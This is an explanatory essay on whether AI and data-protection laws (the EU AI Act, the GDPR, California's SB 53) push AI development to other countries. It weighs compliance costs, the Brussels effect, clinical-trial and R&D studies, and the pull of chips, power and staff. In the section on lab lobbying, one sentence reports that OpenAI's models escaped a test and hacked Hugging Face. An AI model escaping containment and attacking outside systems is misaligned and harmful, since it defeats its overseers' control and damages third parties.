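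Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lab makes a profit of $300 million a year in a territory and would have to spend $10 million of it on compliance. If it stays and complies, it keeps $290 million. If it moves its headquarters abroad but still sells in the territory, it still has to comply, so it keeps $290 million minus the cost of moving. It can avoid spending the $10 million only by giving up its customers there, which would lose it the whole $300 million.

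Startups are in a different position because they usually sell at home first. A Berlin company that makes hiring software will have to meet the AI Act's high-risk duties from its first German customer. A Boston company can sell to Americans for years and deal with the Act only if it expands to Europe. A founder who could start in either city therefore has a reason to choose Boston, even though the law treats both companies alike once they sell in Europe. If the AI Act moves development abroad, it may do so mainly through choices like this one, which don't appear in counts of companies leaving Europe.

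Some rules apply based on where a developer is located rather than where it sells. If a government made labs in its country wait two months before releasing a model anywhere in the world, a lab with half its customers abroad could move and serve that half two months sooner. The government could remove this incentive by covering only domestic releases, but then its labs could release untested models everywhere else.

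Rules that apply wherever a product is sold can also change products in other countries. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect in 2012, because so many companies apply EU rules worldwide. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) distinguishes a de facto effect, in which companies sell EU-compliant products elsewhere, from a de jure effect, in which other governments copy the law. The de facto effect depends on how much it costs to maintain a separate version for Europe. In the example below, a company would earn $200 million from the EU before compliance costs, spend $30 million to make its product comply, and spend another $40 million to maintain two versions.

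| Company's choice | Gain if the compliant version costs it $25 million in profit elsewhere | Gain if that loss is $60 million |
|---|---|---|
| One compliant version worldwide | $145 million | $110 million |
| A separate version for the EU | $130 million | $130 million |
| Leave the EU | $0 | $0 |

The company prefers one version in the first case and two in the second. It would leave Europe only if serving that market cost more than it was worth. Siegmann and Anderljung expected separate versions to be expensive when a developer has to make changes early in the design, and they thought a de facto effect especially likely for medical devices and some software for managing workers. Switching off a phone feature in one region is much cheaper, which may be why Apple has done it several times.

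Companies find it hard to give up the European market because Europe buys so much from abroad. Centre for European Reform's *If the "Brussels effect" fades in tech markets* puts Europe's share of the world's services imports at about 30%. But Silicon Continent, a newsletter by a former member of the European Parliament, argues that the EU is too small in digital technology to make everyone follow its lead. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) objects to the spread of EU-style rules itself, because poorer countries that adopt them take on compliance costs that suit a richer economy.

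American states have less freedom than the EU to regulate outsiders, because the Constitution limits state laws that burden trade between states. The Supreme Court recently loosened that limit. *The New Landscape of State Extraterritoriality* explains that the justices unanimously rejected a broad reading of it in a case about a Californian law on how farmers keep pigs, which also affected farmers in other states. a16z, Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm, still considers some state AI proposals vulnerable to challenge under the limit, because it thinks their costs to the rest of the country substantially outweigh their benefits within the state. If courts agreed, a lab might escape a state's rule by moving to another state, so the incentive to leave would be much stronger than it is now.

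### What moved after the GDPR

The most direct attempt to measure development leaving Europe because of the GDPR concerns clinical trials. In *Implementation of data protection laws in the European Union and in California*, Yom-Tov and Ofran (2022) analysed 249,387 trials that researchers registered on an American government website between January 2011 and July 2021. They used the trend before May 2018 to predict the number of later trials, then compared it with the actual number. Early-stage trials rose well above the prediction in countries without strict data protection laws, but their number did not change significantly in countries that apply the GDPR.

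In the two years after May 2018, trials that tested a treatment increased by 28% in countries without such laws and by 3% in countries with them. This difference doesn't show that trials left Europe. If the first group had started with 50 trials and the second with 100, the second group's share would have fallen from 67% to 62% without any trial moving. Some of the largest increases were in Pakistan, Turkey, Mexico and Egypt, where lower costs or growing health systems could explain them just as well.

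In a second registry, run by the World Health Organization, mid-stage trials dropped significantly in GDPR countries, which is some evidence of a real loss. But late-stage trials dropped in every group of countries, including those without data protection laws, so something else was also reducing the number of trials.

Besides their objections about the grouping of countries and the pandemic, Martin and von Grafenstein point out that the number of trials fluctuated a lot before 2018, so a straight line through those years is a poor basis for a prediction. Yom-Tov and Ofran did plot the figures without COVID-19 trials, but this doesn't remove the pandemic's influence, because hospitals also postponed other trials. Another weakness is that Yom-Tov and Ofran counted the United States among the countries with strict laws because of California's privacy act, which took effect only in January 2020.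 A lawyer for drug companies told BioWorld that European privacy law had increased interest in running trials in the US. If she is right, the study put one of the main destinations in the wrong group.

Yom-Tov and Ofran found no matching shift in the home countries of the scientists who published the trial results. If the GDPR did move trials, it seems to have changed where patients took part and where data was collected, but not where the scientific work was done.

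A rule can also affect location by creating demand that foreign companies meet. The GDPR created customers for privacy software, and American companies came to dominate that market. They weren't escaping the law, and their larger home market and better access to capital would have helped them in almost any software business.

Under the GDPR, a company active in several EU countries deals mainly with the regulator where it has its main European office, which gives it a reason to care which country it chooses. Google, Meta and Apple have those offices in Ireland, but they set up there years before the GDPR, and Ireland's low corporate tax is an obvious reason. OpenAI is a more useful example because it arrived later. In February 2024, less than a year after Italy blocked ChatGPT, it made an Irish subsidiary responsible for Europeans' data, which gave the Irish regulator the leading role. This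 didn't move OpenAI's research out of San Francisco. It also didn't guarantee leniency, since the Irish regulator had fined Meta €1.2 billion. Developers of general-purpose models have no similar choice under the AI Act, because the European Commission itself enforces the rules for those models.

The best evidence that the GDPR moved anything across a border is still that American investors pulled back from European startups. That evidence concerns capital, and no study has followed a large group of founders to find out whether the GDPR made them settle elsewhere.

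### Why Europe lags behind the United States

Bradford's 2024 article, *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, argues that Europe has few large technology companies mostly for reasons other than its heavy regulation. People who expect AI rules to drive development abroad often cite Europe as evidence. A European startup must deal with many languages and national legal systems to grow. European capital markets are smaller and more divided, so growing companies often turn to American investors. Bankruptcy laws in some countries punish failed founders for years, which discourages risky ventures. The United States has also been better at attracting talented immigrants. These differences all predate the GDPR, as do Google, Amazon and Facebook.

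Silicon Continent blames regulation for more of the problem. It describes a small Spanish company that sells to other businesses and had a database of 300,000 firms it could contact. On the day the GDPR took effect, that number fell to 15,000, because the company needed explicit consent. The newsletter also notes that the GDPR lets member states set their own rules in 15 areas. Draghi's report counted about 100 technology laws and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks across the EU. The two explanations overlap, because regulation causes some of the fragmentation that Bradford blames.

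In *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, a discussion paper from the London School of Economics, Tomić and Dragičević (2026) used data on 33 countries from 2005 to 2023 to estimate how much each cause contributes to the gap between European and American spending on research and development, as a share of GDP. Divided capital markets accounted for 51% of the gap, the mix of industries for 48% and public research spending for 34%. (The shares add up to more than 100% because the causes overlap.) The strictness of regulation accounted for only 1.7%, with a confidence interval of −4.0% to 9.7%.

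The 1.7% figure, which is likely to become popular, comes from an OECD index of how far a country's general business rules restrict competition. It doesn't measure the effect of the GDPR or the AI Act. The method also hides any indirect harm from regulation. If the GDPR scared off venture investors, for example, the calculation would attribute the loss to a shortage of venture capital.

Tomić and Dragičević also say that the R&D gap widened gradually, without speeding up when any of the laws was introduced, but their figures don't support this.

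| Period | EU spending on R&D, % of GDP | US spending on R&D, % of GDP | Gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–17 | 1.98 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| 2018–20 | 2.13 | 3.21 | 1.08 |
| 2021–23 | 2.22 | 3.55 | 1.33 |

The gap was 0.82 points in 2005 and no wider just before the GDPR took effect. Almost all of the widening came afterwards. But European spending kept rising, and the gap grew mainly because American spending rose sharply, so the timing doesn't show that the GDPR was the cause. The venture capital studies have the same problem, because an American boom began at about the same time as the law.

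The paper's patent results are mixed. European applications for privacy technology grew by 22.6% after the GDPR, compared with 47.4% for American ones. When Tomić and Dragičević counted only patents they considered high-quality, Europe's grew faster, by 70.9% compared with 44.2%. But they defined high quality as having applicants from more than one country or inventors from at least three countries. A team from France, Belgium and Germany would meet that definition but one from California, Texas and New York wouldn't, so the filter may measure cross-border teamwork as much as quality. They also found that European AI patents grew faster than American ones, but their data from after the Commission proposed the AI Act covered only 2021, three years before it became law.

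Tomić and Dragičević also tested for a brain drain by comparing where the inventors of AI patents lived with where the applicant companies were based. Each year from 2018 to 2022, European companies applied for 22 to 47 more patents with American-resident inventors than American companies did with European-resident ones. Tomić and Dragičević conclude that talent flows towards Europe. The figures fit the opposite conclusion at least as well, because a European company that opens a laboratory in California would produce the same pattern. A French researcher who moves to California and joins an American company wouldn't appear in the comparison, since both the inventor and the applicant would count as American.

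Bradford's explanation fits the long history better, because the American lead predates the regulation. Regulation may have added to Europe's difficulties since 2018, but there is no reliable estimate of how much.

### Moves since the AI laws took effect

No leading lab is known to have left California because of SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, or the EU because of its duties for general-purpose models, which began in August 2025. The lack of departures so far makes a mass exodus unlikely, but a small effect could easily have gone unnoticed. If each of ten labs had a 5% chance of leaving within a year, the chance that none would leave would be 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or 60%. If each had a 30% chance, it would be only 3%.

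Other departures from California may be responses to a proposed tax on billionaires rather than to SB 53. Mossdorf points out in *Missing Link* that the tax would apply to people who were resident in the state on 1 January 2026, the day SB 53 took effect. Page moved Dynatomics' address two days earlier, and The Real Deal treats the move as part of his tax planning. Bloomberg Government's *Boston Seizes on California Billionaire Tax to Lure AI Talent* (2026) reports that politicians and business leaders in Massachusetts were using the tax to attract AI founders. Comparing the number of AI companies leaving California before and after January 2026 would therefore capture the effects of both measures. Some companies have grown there anyway. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, reportedly signed its first office lease in San Francisco in November 2025, two months after Governor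 Newsom signed SB 53 (Fortune (2026)).

Hiring may also be a better measure than the location of headquarters. Fiscal Reality Check, a newsletter that tracked 23 of California's largest listed employers from 2015 to early 2026, argues that the state's losses appear in hiring. Companies such as Tesla and Oracle still have large sites in California, but the state hasn't kept its share of the jobs they create. The period began long before SB 53, so the law can't explain the trend, but tracking hiring could show whether AI labs start to put more of their new research jobs elsewhere.

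The labs' lobbying doesn't suggest that they plan to leave. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026, after its own models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Two months later, Anthropic told Governor Newsom that the state should be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*). A company may support a stricter law to repair its reputation or to avoid a law it likes even less, but a lab that found the current law too burdensome would be unlikely to ask for a stricter one.

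Developers also have fewer places to move to avoid such rules than they did a year ago. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) note in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

Evidence from Europe is even thinner, because few leading labs had done much research there before the rules. Anthropic announced new offices in Paris and Munich in November 2025, three months after the EU's duties began, so the duties evidently didn't deter it from doing business there. But opening an office to serve European customers doesn't show that a company would train models there. The high-risk duties, which would affect European startups most, don't begin until December 2027.

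### What ties training to a place

The largest training runs need at least tens of thousands of advanced chips, a lot of electricity and a small group of people who know how to use them. All three limit where a lab can move.

Computing has already moved away from the labs' headquarters. OpenAI is based in San Francisco but uses a data centre in Abilene, Texas, and Anthropic uses one that Amazon built in Indiana. Construction at both sites began before SB 53 passed, so the law can't be the reason for the move. Using data centres in other states doesn't exempt either company from SB 53, because the law defines a developer by the training it conducts or starts (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2025), regardless of where the chips are.

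Electricity prices matter far more than compliance costs when a lab chooses where to build a data centre. A data centre that draws 500 megawatts all year uses about 4.4 billion kilowatt-hours, which cost $263 million at 6 cents each. If the price were twice as high, the lab would pay another $263 million a year, about 26 times the $10 million we assumed for complying with SB 53. Draghi's report found that European companies pay two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. That difference alone would be a good reason to train models in Texas rather than Germany, even if both had the same laws.

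Export controls on chips and models make it harder for an American lab to leave the country. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China and some other countries, so a lab that moved to one of them would need a licence or have to use worse hardware. The government can also restrict models, as it did with two of Anthropic's in June 2026. A lab that tried to take its best model abroad to avoid an American safety rule could face a similar restriction.

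AI labs' strongest tie to California is their staff. Many of the researchers who can run AI development projects live around San Francisco, and the state doesn't enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. If a lab moved to another country, rivals that stayed in the area could immediately hire everyone who preferred not to move.

These ties are much weaker for startups that build on other companies' models. Such a startup needs a few engineers and an internet connection, so a founder can start one almost anywhere. A rule that imposes broad duties is therefore more likely to affect where startups are founded than a disclosure rule is to make a leading lab move. Computing could also move abroad more easily if other countries with cheap power, such as those around the Persian Gulf, get enough advanced chips. The US government largely controls whether they do.

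### Whether unilateral rules hand rivals the lead

A country can lose its lead in AI without any company moving, if its rules slow its own labs but not foreign ones. Critics of unilateral rules argue that losing the lead would be bad for safety as well as for the economy, because the most capable models would then come from countries that regulate less or might use them for military purposes. They argue that this added danger could outweigh a slight improvement in the safety of American models.

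The argument is strongest when the lead is short. In October 2026, the best open-weight model in cybersecurity, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six or seven months behind the best closed models. Anthropic's 19-day interruption in June was about a tenth of that gap. A delay of 7.2 months, the extra time a new kind of medical device spends in review, would have eliminated it.

However, a lab can keep training its next model while a regulator tests a finished one, so a delayed release need not shrink its technical lead. The lab loses sales during the wait, which could eventually leave it with less money for research, but a few weeks' lost revenue wouldn't set a leading lab back by several months. The delays don't necessarily add up either. If every model takes three weeks to clear and the lab keeps working in the meantime, the tenth model comes out three weeks late, just as the first did.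 By contrast, a rule that stopped labs from training models would reduce the lead by a month for every month of waiting, unless rivals also stopped.

Delaying the release of a better model can slow some rivals, because they can't easily train their own models on its answers (a technique called distillation) until it is available. A safety rule can protect a lab's lead more directly by requiring the lab to guard its models against theft, as the upper tier of the EU's AI Act does. A foreign government that stole a lab's best model would immediately gain months of progress.

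Rivals also face some rules. China's security assessments are largely about political control, but they still take time. American chip controls hold Chinese labs back further. However, a government can't count on a rival's rules staying in place, and a country that expects to win a military advantage from AI might exempt its own projects from them.

The case against acting alone is weak for a disclosure rule, because compliance takes too small a share of a leading lab's budget to change who leads. For an approval rule, its strength depends largely on how quickly the government works and whether labs can continue their research during the review. The case is strongest against a long halt to training by one country, which is partly why supporters of such a halt generally want other countries to join.

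The usual remedy when development moves abroad is to apply a country's rules to foreign companies that sell there, but this works less well for foreign open-weight models. A government can fine a foreign company that sells in its territory or ban its sales. It has little power over a developer that has no office or customers there and publishes a model for free. Even if a national safety rule covered every lab that sells to the country's citizens, people there could still download such a model and run it on their own computers.
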